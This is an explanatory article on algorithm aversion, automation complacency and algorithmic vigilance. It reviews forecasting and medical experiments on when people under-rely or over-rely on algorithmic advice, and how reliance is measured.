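# Algorithm Aversion, Automation Complacency and Algorithmic Vigilance in Human-AI Teams

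## What are algorithm aversion, automation complacency and algorithmic vigilance?

Algorithm aversion and automation complacency are opposite mistakes people make when a computer system advises them or does part of a job for them. An averse person rejects an algorithm's advice, or gives it too little weight, even though following it would give better results. A complacent person checks an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, and so misses its failures. Most of the research on these mistakes comes from forecasting, aviation and medicine. In *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022) proposed "algorithmic vigilance" as the target between the two, in which a person relies on an algorithm and stays alert to the cases where it errs.

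Suppose a urologist is examining a patient's bladder through a camera, and software outlines likely tumours on her screen. It outlines a flat red patch that she thinks is inflammation. The patch could also be carcinoma in situ, a flat cancer of the bladder lining that can look much the same, and only a biopsy can tell them apart. She remembers that the software outlined a harmless scar the week before, so she moves on without taking a biopsy and misses a cancer. If she often dismisses the software's outlines like this, and the software classifies red patches more accurately than she does over many patients, she is showing algorithm aversion.

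The software could also outline nothing when she suspects cancer, and she could defer to it. Or, after four hundred examinations in which the software missed nothing, she may have slipped into watching for outlines instead of inspecting the bladder wall, and not notice the patch at all when the software does not outline it. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, a review of such systems, warns of clinicians who defer to the system without asking whether its recommendation fits the patient, and of others who ignore correct recommendations because the system is opaque, because it reduces their autonomy, or because of the social norms around them.

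### Terms

Complacency is a failure to look, while automation bias is following an automated recommendation, or the lack of one, instead of seeking or heeding other evidence. Writers often conflate the two, and *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, treats them under a single heading. They can lead to the same error, as with the urologist who never sees the patch and the one who sees it but defers to the empty screen. They also overlap when a person never seeks the evidence, but the clear cases call for different help. More time at the screen might help the first urologist notice the patch, but it would do little for the second, who had already seen it.

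Automation bias can cause errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a false alert. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* links both errors to the limits of human attention, which fatigue, complexity and multitasking strain further.

Human factors researchers, who study how people operate machines, have never agreed on an exact definition of complacency. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) gives a working definition with three parts: a person is monitoring automation, she checks it less often than she should, and the performance of the whole system visibly suffers. Because the definition requires a visible effect on performance, an observer can identify complacency only after something has gone wrong, or in a simulator where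 experimenters make it go wrong, and the habit may be years old by then.

A related term is "loafing", which psychologists use for putting in less effort when working in a group. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, apply the term to people who mindlessly follow a machine's recommendations because they are reluctant to think them through. They suggest that a run of correct decisions by the machine can lead to this habit.

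"Algorithm aversion" has a strict and a loose sense. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* reports that some scholars use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option, while others use it for any basic disapproval of an algorithm that might be superior. A patient who dislikes the idea of computer diagnosis but knows nothing about its accuracy is averse only in the loose sense. The strict sense is more useful for judging whether someone has made a mistake, because rejecting a bad algorithm is not a mistake. Algorithm appreciation means that people give the same advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

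None of these terms refers to trust, which is an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is what she does with the advice, whether she follows it, adjusts it or ignores it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes people who say they trust an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the risk seems high. It also cites a cross-cultural study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence about reliance. Separating the two also avoids a philosophical dispute, since even philosophers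 who hold that nobody can properly trust a machine accept that people rely on machines.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Medical writers often describe this aim as calibrating trust. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* describes automation bias and algorithm aversion as opposite failures of calibration.

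"Vigilance" has an older and narrower meaning than the one Zerilli and his co-authors gave it. In human factors, it is the ability to attend to a source of signals for a long time while staying alert for one particular signal, as a radar operator must. The *Survey of Human Models* cites self-reports and measurements of blood flow in the brain as evidence that sustained vigilance carries a high workload. Algorithmic vigilance adds reliance to alertness, and whether people can keep up both is an open question. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a study of trust in AI in China, found that trust could go together with a sharper awareness of risk, so reliance and alertness seem compatible, at least as attitudes.

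Zerilli and his co-authors expected two measures to promote vigilance better than explanations do. One is dynamic task allocation, in which control can pass back and forth between person and machine as conditions change. The other is showing users how well the system performs and how confident it is in each answer. Stated confidence is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time.

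### The four outcomes of advice

Advice is either right or wrong, and a person either accepts or rejects it.

| | The person accepts the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | The system has helped, or has confirmed what the person already thought | Under-reliance, the error of algorithm aversion |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance, the error of complacency and automation bias | The person has caught the system's error |

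Some experimenters define the mistakes directly by these outcomes. Natali et al. (2026) gave people logic puzzles and a simulated AI assistant, and defined automation bias as the degree to which the AI misled its users and aversion as the rejection of its accurate recommendations. Both are easy to count, but an outcome is poor evidence of how a person reached it. A complacent urologist's record looks excellent until her software fails, because the advice she accepts is mostly right. A careful colleague may study an ambiguous patch for a minute and still accept wrong advice. Telling the two apart takes many cases, and preferably a record of how they checked, such as where each of them looked and for how long.

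The two errors also cause different harms. A urologist who wrongly dismisses an outline may leave a cancer to grow, while one who wrongly accepts it performs a needless biopsy. When the software outlines nothing, wrongly accepting its result may leave a cancer to grow, and wrongly dismissing it leads to a needless biopsy. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* calls over-reliance often the more dangerous error. In its example, a hiring algorithm is biased against minorities, and a reviewer whose job is to catch the bias may pass it on or make it worse. Zerilli and his co-authors, by contrast, expect that curbing aversion will matter more in the longer term than curbing excessive appreciation.

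### How researchers measure reliance

For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice. A participant makes a first estimate alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor expects a patient to stay in hospital for 4 days. An algorithm predicts 8 days, and the doctor settles on 5. The weight of advice is (5 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.25, so the doctor has moved a quarter of the way toward the algorithm's prediction. A value of 0 means that the advice had no effect, 0.5 that the doctor split the difference, and 1 that she adopted the advice. A value below 0 means that she moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 that she overshot it. If the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the case is excluded from the data.

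Whether 0.25 is too low depends on who is more accurate. In the simplest model, neither the doctor nor the algorithm errs systematically in one direction, and their errors are independent. The weight that minimizes the expected squared error is then h² / (h² + a²), where h is the standard deviation of the doctor's errors and a is that of the algorithm's. With h at 4 days and a at 2 days, the best weight is 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8, and the doctor should have said 7.2 days. Her weight of 0.25 clearly underweights the algorithm's estimate. If the two were equally accurate, the best weight would be 0.5.

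Experiments on appreciation instead give two groups identical advice, tell one group that it comes from an algorithm and the other that it comes from a person, and compare how much weight each group gives it. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for the algorithm and 0.3 for the person, when 0.8 would have been best. These participants show appreciation because they preferred the algorithm to the person, but they also show aversion in the strict sense because they used good advice too little. Some of the apparent contradiction between studies may come from these different standards of comparison, and some from wording. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites research in which the way experimenters described the human and the algorithm changed how competent each seemed, which changed the result.

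When the answer is a choice rather than a number, researchers measure how often people switch to the advice. Among cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice, they report the share where the final answer matches it. This share can be badly misleading on its own. In a hypothetical example, two urologists each judge the same 200 patches as cancer or not. Each first agrees with the software on 160 patches, and the shared answer is right on 150 of those. Each disagrees with it on the other 40, where the software is right on 30 and the urologist on 10. Alone, each urologist would score 160 out of 200, and the software would score 180.

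Both urologists switch to the software's answer in 20 of the 40 disagreements. One switches 18 times when the software is right and twice when it is wrong, and ends with 176 correct answers. Her colleague switches 12 times when it is right and 8 times when it is wrong, and ends with 164. The first relies on the software far more appropriately, but this is visible only when right and wrong advice are counted separately. She still has fewer correct answers than the software, which gets 180 on its own. To achieve complementarity, which means that a team performs better than either its human or its AI member would alone, she would have to end up right in more than 30 of the 40 disagreements.

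### Two research traditions

The study of algorithm aversion grew out of research on judgement. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* whether clinicians who weigh up a patient's data in their heads predict better than a formula does. Grove and Meehl later defined the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The clinical method combines data by informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion among colleagues, while the mechanical method uses a fixed procedure such as an equation. Across 136 studies, they found that the mechanical method almost always predicted at least as well as the clinical one.

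The advantage is easy to exaggerate. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate on average. It was substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in many of the rest the two methods performed similarly. Hospitals and parole boards still had a strong case for using a formula, since one that is only as accurate as an expert is usually cheaper.

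These studies tested people against formulas. Researchers focused only later on how people respond when they receive a formula's answer as advice. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a paper on forensic science, dates the change to the spread of algorithms in the 1990s, after which psychologists worked less on proving algorithms superior and more on why people resist them. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this resistance "algorithm aversion" in 2015, in experiments on forecasters who had seen an algorithm err.

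The idea of complacency came from human factors research, much of it on aircraft cockpits, where the automation was already running and the operator's job was to watch it. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described how people deal with automation using four terms. Use is when operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people who do the remaining work, which may encourage both misuse and disuse.

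Parasuraman and Riley blamed disuse largely on false alarms, and on designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. If a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, an alarm that detects 99 per cent of faults but also goes off on 1 per cent of fault-free flights will give about one true alarm and ten false ones over 1,000 flights. A pilot who learns from experience to doubt this alarm is being reasonable, but she may then ignore a true one.

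Human factors researchers recognized both mistakes early. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, started from the finding that operators often under-use automated aids and often over-rely on them. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, linked both misuse and disuse to users' attitudes, including trust. Economists have since found both mistakes in their own experiments. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, surveyed work from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that neither aversion nor appreciation alone explains the findings, because people may neglect beneficial systems and may also over-rely on deficient ones.

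Zerilli and colleagues joined the two traditions by placing the forecaster's resistance and the operator's inattention on one spectrum. They named the extremes opposition and loafing, and treated vigilance as the ideal mid-point. They could then judge any remedy by whether it brings people closer to vigilance from whichever side they start, whereas the two fields had mostly studied remedies separately.

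## Why do people reject algorithmic advice that is better than their own judgement?

The best-known evidence comes from five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which tested whether seeing an algorithm work, and therefore make mistakes, makes people less willing to use it.

In the first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read a few facts about real past applicants, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality. They then forecast each applicant's percentile rank among classmates on a measure that combined grades, the respect of fellow students and later career success. The researchers had built a statistical model that used the same facts to forecast these ranks.

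Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the answers, a third saw both their own forecasts and the model's, and a control group had no practice. Before a paid round of ten forecasts, everyone had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for the whole round. Each forecast that counted earned a dollar if it was within 5 percentiles of the truth.

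Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by betting on the model, compared with $1.38 by betting on their own forecasts. But those who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it than those who had not, and across the five experiments most of those who had seen it bet on the human.

In the second experiment, everyone saw both records, and the researchers varied the payment rule. Experiments 3a and 3b were run online and asked people to rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model made about half as much error as people did on this task. In the fourth experiment, participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's. The errors in the table are averages from the practice rounds, and the last column compares people who saw both records with people who had not seen the model. The gaps between these groups are rough estimates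 from the published chi-square tests and assume that about half of all participants chose the model.

| Experiment | Participants | Model's error | Human error | Drop in choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students, model or self | 361 | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | about 40 points |
| 2: students, model or self | 206 | 22.6 percentiles | 29.1 percentiles | no comparison group |
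| 3a: airline passengers, model or self | 410 | 4.3 ranks | 8.5 ranks | about 13 points |
| 3b: airline passengers, model or self | 1,036 | 4.4 ranks | 8.3 ranks | about 15 points |
| 4: students, model or another person | 354 | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | about 24 points |

The drop in how often people chose the model was largest where the model was only slightly better than they were. In the first experiment, 29 of the 90 people who saw both their own results and the model's had done at least as well as the model over the 15 practice forecasts, so those results gave them no reason to prefer it. Dietvorst and his co-authors therefore repeated the analysis with only the people who had seen the model outperform them. They still chose it less often than people who had never seen its results, although in experiment 3a the difference was no longer statistically significant.

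### Intolerance of machine error

Dietvorst and his co-authors concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.0 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.5 among people who had watched it make forecasts. People made larger errors than the model, but their confidence in their own forecasts fell only from 2.7 to 2.5 after practice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

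In the airline experiment, watching the model perform made people's estimates of its accuracy worse. Those who had seen both the model's record and their own estimated that the model was off by 6.5 ranks on average, when the true figure was 4.4. They correctly estimated their own average error at 8.3. People who had seen neither record guessed 5.1 for the model.

Another measure from the same experiment fits the theory less well. The control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and expected to rank 17 perfectly themselves. The true figures were 6 and 2. After watching the model, people lowered their expectation of it to 15, and after making their own forecasts, they lowered their expectation of themselves to 8. Some of the lost faith in the model was therefore a sensible correction of a large overestimate, and people's expectations of themselves also roughly halved.

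That correction cannot explain their choice, though, because they still thought the model was better on both measures. They may have chosen the human partly because people treat human judgement as the default. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform.

### Do mistakes on easy tasks cost more?

The models in these experiments were simple formulas. Generative AI, which produces text or images on request, makes stranger mistakes. It can fail at a task a child could do just after succeeding at one that most adults could not. Researchers call this uneven ability a "jagged frontier". A failure on an easy task might make people less willing to use the system than a failure on a hard one would, because it makes the system seem unpredictable.

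In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had each of 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, which were either the simplest or the most complex.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned 50 cents. For each diagram the computer drew a random price, and a participant whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. This rule gives people a reason to bid what the chance is worth to them. Someone who expects the tool to succeed 70 per cent of the time, and who does not mind risk, should bid 35 cents.

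Failures on easy tasks did not reduce reliance significantly more than failures on hard ones. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy tasks and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. More failures did reduce reliance, with an average bid of 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

Easy failures seem to lower people's opinion of the tool. Earlier experiments by other researchers found that people judge a system less accurate after it fails at something easy. In the new experiment, easy failures lowered people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than hard failures did. Easy failures also lowered bids among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, when they had seen five failures. Anthis and colleagues found this subgroup by exploring the data afterwards, so the result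 needs a fresh test. The main comparison also used average bids, so it could have missed participants who learned the pattern and bid less on simple diagrams and more on complex ones.

If the tool's success rate in the demonstration carried over, the chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five. Bids fell by only 6 cents, compared with the 20-cent fall in value. These participants undervalued the tool in both cases, but they did not overreact to its errors. Some of the undervaluing may be reasonable, since they had to write the prompts themselves and may have doubted their ability to do so, and some people dislike gambles.

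### A taste for near-perfect forecasts

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, reported nine studies with 4,820 participants and argued that people reject algorithms because they have "diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error". The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 5 bothers them more than the difference between being off by 20 and off by 25. On this account, people can reject algorithms without having any special dislike of machines.

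People may choose the worse forecaster if each additional unit of error bothers them less than the last. Suppose a human forecaster is exactly right half the time and off by 20 the other half, while an algorithm is always off by 8. The human's average error is 10, so the algorithm is better. But if a person's displeasure equals the square root of the error, the human causes an average displeasure of (0 + 4.5) / 2, or about 2.2, and the algorithm causes 2.8. This person prefers the human because the chance of a perfect forecast outweighs the chance of a large error.

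The theory predicts that people will resist algorithms most when outcomes are hard to predict, because even the best algorithm will then seldom be nearly perfect. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes this work as showing that people accept a higher risk of very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones. That gamble would make sense if a slightly wrong forecast were as useless as a very wrong one, but the model still earned more in the first experiment of 2015, which paid only for forecasts that came close.

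Another result from 2015 is hard to reconcile with this theory. In every condition where the researchers asked, participants thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast, so they are unlikely to have chosen the human for a better chance of perfection. A different experiment by Dietvorst may help explain their choice. According to Chicago Booth, participants who learned that the algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal stuck with human forecasting, even though they believed the algorithm would do better than they would. They judged the algorithm against their goal when they should have compared it with the alternative. People can therefore reject an algorithm without believing that the human has a better chance of perfection, if they hold the algorithm to a high standard that they don't apply to the human.

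### The belief that algorithms neglect what is unique about a person

Medical patients also worry that an AI provider will overlook their unusual characteristics and circumstances. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) called this concern "uniqueness neglect" and used it to explain their finding that people were less willing to use healthcare from an AI provider than from a human one, and would pay less for it. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted more strongly.

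In their most persuasive experiments, which removed the worry, resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized, when the AI only supported a human provider's decision, and when the patient was somebody else. The last result is hard to explain if people simply think that AI is inaccurate, because they would then have objected on the other patient's behalf as well.

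The forecasting experiments of 2015 show a similar pattern. Dietvorst and his colleagues asked people whether they or the model were better at treating each case individually. People forecasting students' success rated themselves better, while those in the larger of the two airline experiments rated the model better, presumably because few people worry that a formula will miss what is special about an individual US state.

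Critics who reanalysed the medical data found that people preferred the human provider only when both providers had equally good records, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it performed better. Longoni and Bonezzi (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI. They see resistance as one consideration that people weigh against others, such as cost and performance.

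Both sides can be right, but not every choice that uniqueness neglect explains is algorithm aversion in the strict sense. A patient who chooses a human doctor over an equally accurate machine gives up no accuracy. Uniqueness neglect leads to a mistake only when people reject a more accurate machine, either because the concern outweighs the gain in accuracy or because they do not believe the gain applies to them.

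In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found that people resist medical AI partly because they find it hard to understand how it decides, and partly because they wrongly believe they understand how a doctor decides.

### Tasks that seem subjective

People also seem to rely less on algorithms when they see a task as a matter of opinion. Researchers usually credit this finding to *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019). *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites earlier experiments in which people relied more on friends than on recommender systems when choosing books, films and jokes, although Logg and her co-authors found a preference for algorithms in other kinds of task.

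Preferring human advice is hard to call a mistake when the task is a matter of taste. A friend may know that you hate films about dogs, and the only test of a joke is whether you laugh. The preference becomes a problem when a task feels subjective but has a measurable outcome, such as judging which applicant will do well in a job. In the 2015 experiments, the share of people choosing the model fell more for forecasts about students than for forecasts about airline passengers, which fits this idea. But the two tasks also differed in how far the model outperformed people and in the number of paid forecasts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

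### Overestimating one's own skill

A person who overrates her own judgement will reject good advice even if she judges the algorithm accurately. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tested this by giving 249 people multiple-choice logic questions. Participants answered each question alone, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change their own. The system answered four of every six questions correctly. After six questions, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

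Participants who overestimated their score switched to the system's answer in 32 per cent of disagreements, compared with 53 per cent for those who estimated it accurately. When the system was right and the participant was initially wrong, overestimators took its advice 27 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the accurate group. The overestimators' final accuracy was 45 per cent, but they would have reached 67 per cent by copying the system every time.

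This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers sorted people using the scores they wanted to explain. Suppose everyone estimated that they had answered four of six questions correctly. Anyone who rejected good advice and got two right would count as an overestimator, and anyone who took it and got all six right would count as an underestimator. Overconfidence may cause people to reject advice, but rejecting good advice also lowers their scores, which makes them look overconfident.

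The same problem affects the results of the tutorial, which showed some participants their mistakes and explained the right answers. It brought people's estimates closer to their scores. Accuracy then rose from 46 to 51 per cent among those who had overestimated themselves, which was not a significant change, and fell from 73 to 55 per cent among those who had underestimated themselves. The researchers suggest that the second group came to feel superior to the system. A simpler explanation is luck, since people who score unusually well or badly on six questions tend to score closer to the average on the next six.

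The second of the 2015 experiments offers better evidence because it randomly assigned participants to easy or stricter accuracy targets, which affected their confidence. The easy target paid a dollar for every forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth. Participants with this target rated their own forecasting higher than the others did (3.2 against 2.7 on the five-point scale), rated the model about the same, and were less likely to choose it. The researchers collected these ratings after the choice, so some participants may have been justifying the choice they had already made.

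Real expertise can also make people rely less on algorithmic advice. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, cited in the 2015 paper, people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula and performed worse as a result. In another study, described by He and his co-authors, people who considered themselves very familiar with a game relied less on an intelligent assistant, even though they reported trusting it more.

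### Letting people modify the forecast

If people object to a formula partly because they cannot intervene when they think it has gone wrong, letting them intervene might make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). The numbers below come from an earlier draft of the paper, which had four experiments.

In the first experiment, 288 people forecast the percentile ranks of 20 high school students on a mathematics test. The researchers told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged or use only their own, 32 per cent chose the model. When they could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it. When they could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts by any amount, 73 per cent chose it.

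People cared very little about how much control they had over the model's forecasts, as long as they had some. In a later experiment with 816 online participants, 47 per cent accepted the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share was 71 per cent when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71 per cent with a limit of 5, and 68 per cent with a limit of 2. Most did not use the full adjustment allowed. Those with a limit of 2 percentiles moved forecasts by 1.3 on average.

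Modification usually adds errors, since people often make a good forecast worse when they adjust it. Two of the experiments used the same test-score task with online participants, and their figures give a rough idea of how much added error the higher uptake can absorb. People who used the model unchanged had an average error of 18.2 percentiles, and people who relied on themselves had an average error of 24.5. If 47 per cent accept a fixed model, the average error for the whole group is

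0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 = 21.5

If 70 per cent accept a model that they can adjust, the group does better overall as long as the adjusters' average error, x, satisfies

0.70 × x + 0.30 × 24.5 < 21.5

which means that x must be below about 20.2. Adjustment can therefore add about 2 percentiles of error before it cancels the gain from higher use.

People who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, statistically no different from the model's own. People who could adjust them without limit had an average error of 20.3, enough to cancel the whole gain. The calculation is approximate because participants chose their own method, and the more careless forecasters may have been more likely to rely on themselves.

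In one experiment, letting people change a model's forecasts made them more willing to use it but no more accurate. The 1,040 online participants ranked states by number of airline passengers. Of those who could change ten of the model's forecasts by any amount, 77 per cent accepted it, compared with 47 per cent of those who could not change any. The two groups were about equally accurate because many people in the first group made large changes, and those who turned the model down forecast especially badly. Limiting the size of each change worked better than limiting the number of changes.

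Participants who could modify the model's forecasts in a first round were also more satisfied with the process and lost less confidence in the model after learning how large the errors had been. In the second round, 30 per cent of them chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12 per cent of those who had had no control in the first. For this group, a little control increased reliance, at least over the 20 forecasts of one sitting.

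The participants were students and online workers who had no special knowledge of what they were forecasting, and Dietvorst and his co-authors suggested testing professionals. The difference matters for this remedy because a professional may know something that is missing from the model.

### When rejection is reasonable

Suppose the urologist's software outlines a red patch, and she knows that the patient has just had a treatment that inflames the bladder lining. The software uses only the image, so its better record over many patients is a poor guide to this one, and she may be right to give its outline less weight.

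Experts sometimes use such knowledge well. Dietvorst and his co-authors cite a 2009 study of supply-chain companies by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in which experts adjusted an algorithm's sales forecasts. Their large adjustments reduced the error, but their many small ones did not help. The remedy in the previous section, a tight limit on adjustments, would have blocked the useful changes and allowed the useless ones. Such a limit suits people who have only the model's own data, but for people who know more, it is better to allow a limited number of large changes.

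People feel they have information the model lacks even when they do not. The participants who adjusted the test-score forecasts knew that the model used all the facts they had. Asking the person to name the fact that the model lacks is a useful check. "She had the treatment three weeks ago" is a reason to override the software, but "this patch looks wrong to me" is a much weaker one if the software is better at assessing how patches look.

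Blame can give people a good reason to reject better advice, even when doing so harms others. The 2015 paper cites Shaffer and colleagues (2013), who found that people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. Suppose a doctor is wrong in 10 per cent of cases when she relies on her own judgement and 8 per cent when she follows an algorithm, but receives 1.5 times as much blame for a mistake made on the algorithm's advice. Over 100 cases, she would receive 8 × 1.5 = 12 units of blame if she followed the algorithm and 10 if she relied on herself. Rejecting the advice therefore reduces her blame, but two more patients get the wrong diagnosis. More evidence of the algorithm's accuracy would not change her mind unless its advantage over her became much larger, so a hospital that wanted her to use it would have to change how it assigns blame.

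People may also have no good evidence that the algorithm is better. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) call a preference for humans in such cases a "softer" form of aversion. Caution is sensible when a system is untested, and even a published error rate may not show people whether the algorithm is better than they are. The test-score participants knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, but nobody told them how far off their own estimates were likely to be, so they could not tell whether the model was worth using.

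When people do get a direct comparison, its form seems to matter. In the medical studies, people who knew that the AI had the better record preferred it. In the forecasting experiments, many people rejected the model even after watching it outperform them case by case. The studies differ in other ways, but one possible reason is that a summary gives only the overall result, while a person who watches each forecast also sees every mistake. A hospital introducing the bladder software could test this by giving some of its urologists a summary that compares their accuracy with the software's on the same patients, before they see it make a mistake.

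## Do people generally distrust algorithms?

As Logg and colleagues point out, the 2015 experiments tested how people respond after seeing an algorithm make mistakes. Other researchers often cite them as evidence for a broader claim, that people distrust algorithms in general. In the experiments Logg and colleagues published in 2019, participants knew nothing about the algorithm's record. They gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people.

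Most of these experiments measured the weight of advice, and the advice was usually the average of many earlier participants' estimates. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully tell one group that the number came from other people and another that it came from an algorithm. In the first experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the advice "163 pounds", and his actual weight was 164 pounds.

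| Task | Participants | Weight given to the algorithm | Weight given to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast the chart positions of ten songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how much someone would like a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess the man's weight, with one other person as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In the last of these experiments, another 52 people chose their adviser before seeing any advice, and 39 of them chose the algorithm. The results for songs and dates don't necessarily conflict with the finding that people prefer friends' recommendations for books and films, because these participants were predicting other people's tastes rather than being told what they would enjoy themselves.

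Researchers in the field did not expect these results. Logg and her co-authors described the dating experiment to 119 academics, mostly from a mailing list for scholars of judgement and decision making, and offered them a chance of a bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the academics predicted that participants would give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants had given it about 0.1 less.

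People preferred algorithms but still underused them. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human adviser was one person drawn at random from a pool of 314, while the algorithm's advice was based on all 314 estimates. The best weight is 0.5 for one equally skilled stranger and close to 1 for the pooled estimate, because the participant's own guess adds only one more to the 314. Participants gave the stranger's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, which was further below the best weight (by 0.66, compared with 0.26 for the stranger).

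### Experts and people's own judgement

People are less likely to choose an algorithm over their own judgement than over another person's. Logg and her co-authors gave 403 people the airline task from the 2015 experiments and asked whose estimate should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 per cent chose the algorithm, compared with 66 per cent when the alternative was their own.

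The two groups had almost the same confidence in the algorithm (3.80 and 3.72 on average), but their confidence in the human differed, averaging 2.86 when the human was themselves and 2.53 when it was someone else. Many people who turn down an algorithm's estimate may therefore do so because they think well of their own judgement, not because they distrust algorithms.

Experts largely ignored advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. The experts were 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the American government, and the researchers compared them with 301 online participants. Both groups guessed the man's weight and forecast whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July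 2017. The online participants relied more on the algorithm's advice than on advice from people.

The professionals and amateurs were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the professionals were less accurate when it came from the algorithm. Logg and her co-authors concluded that ignoring the algorithm's advice had made the professionals less accurate. Three events are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since the advice on one of them was poor. It put the chance of sanctions at 12 per cent, and a government imposed them on 29 December. Still, most real systems advise professionals, and the professionals in this study did not share the amateurs' preference for algorithms.

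### Why aversion and appreciation can both be real

The results of the 2015 and 2019 experiments are consistent for people who had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the 2015 control groups, participants either preferred the model to the human or were about evenly split between the two.

Studies differ in whether participants have seen the algorithm err, what the algorithm does, and whom it is compared with. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of consumers' responses to AI, combined 440 results from 76,142 participants. It reports them as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. A negative d means people responded less favourably to the AI than to a human.

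The average was −0.21, which is small. If scores follow a bell curve and you pick at random one person who rated the human and one who rated the AI, the human will have the higher rating about 56 per cent of the time. The figures below come from *Descriptive Statistics*, the results tables that accompany the meta-analysis.

| What the studies had in common | Results | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| The human was an expert | 355 | −0.27 |
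| The human was not an expert | 83 | 0.01 |
| The AI had extensive autonomy | 351 | −0.28 |
| The AI had limited autonomy | 86 | −0.05 |
| The AI performed worse than the human | 28 | −0.53 |
| The AI performed as well as the human | 102 | −0.23 |
| The AI performed better than the human | 35 | −0.11 |

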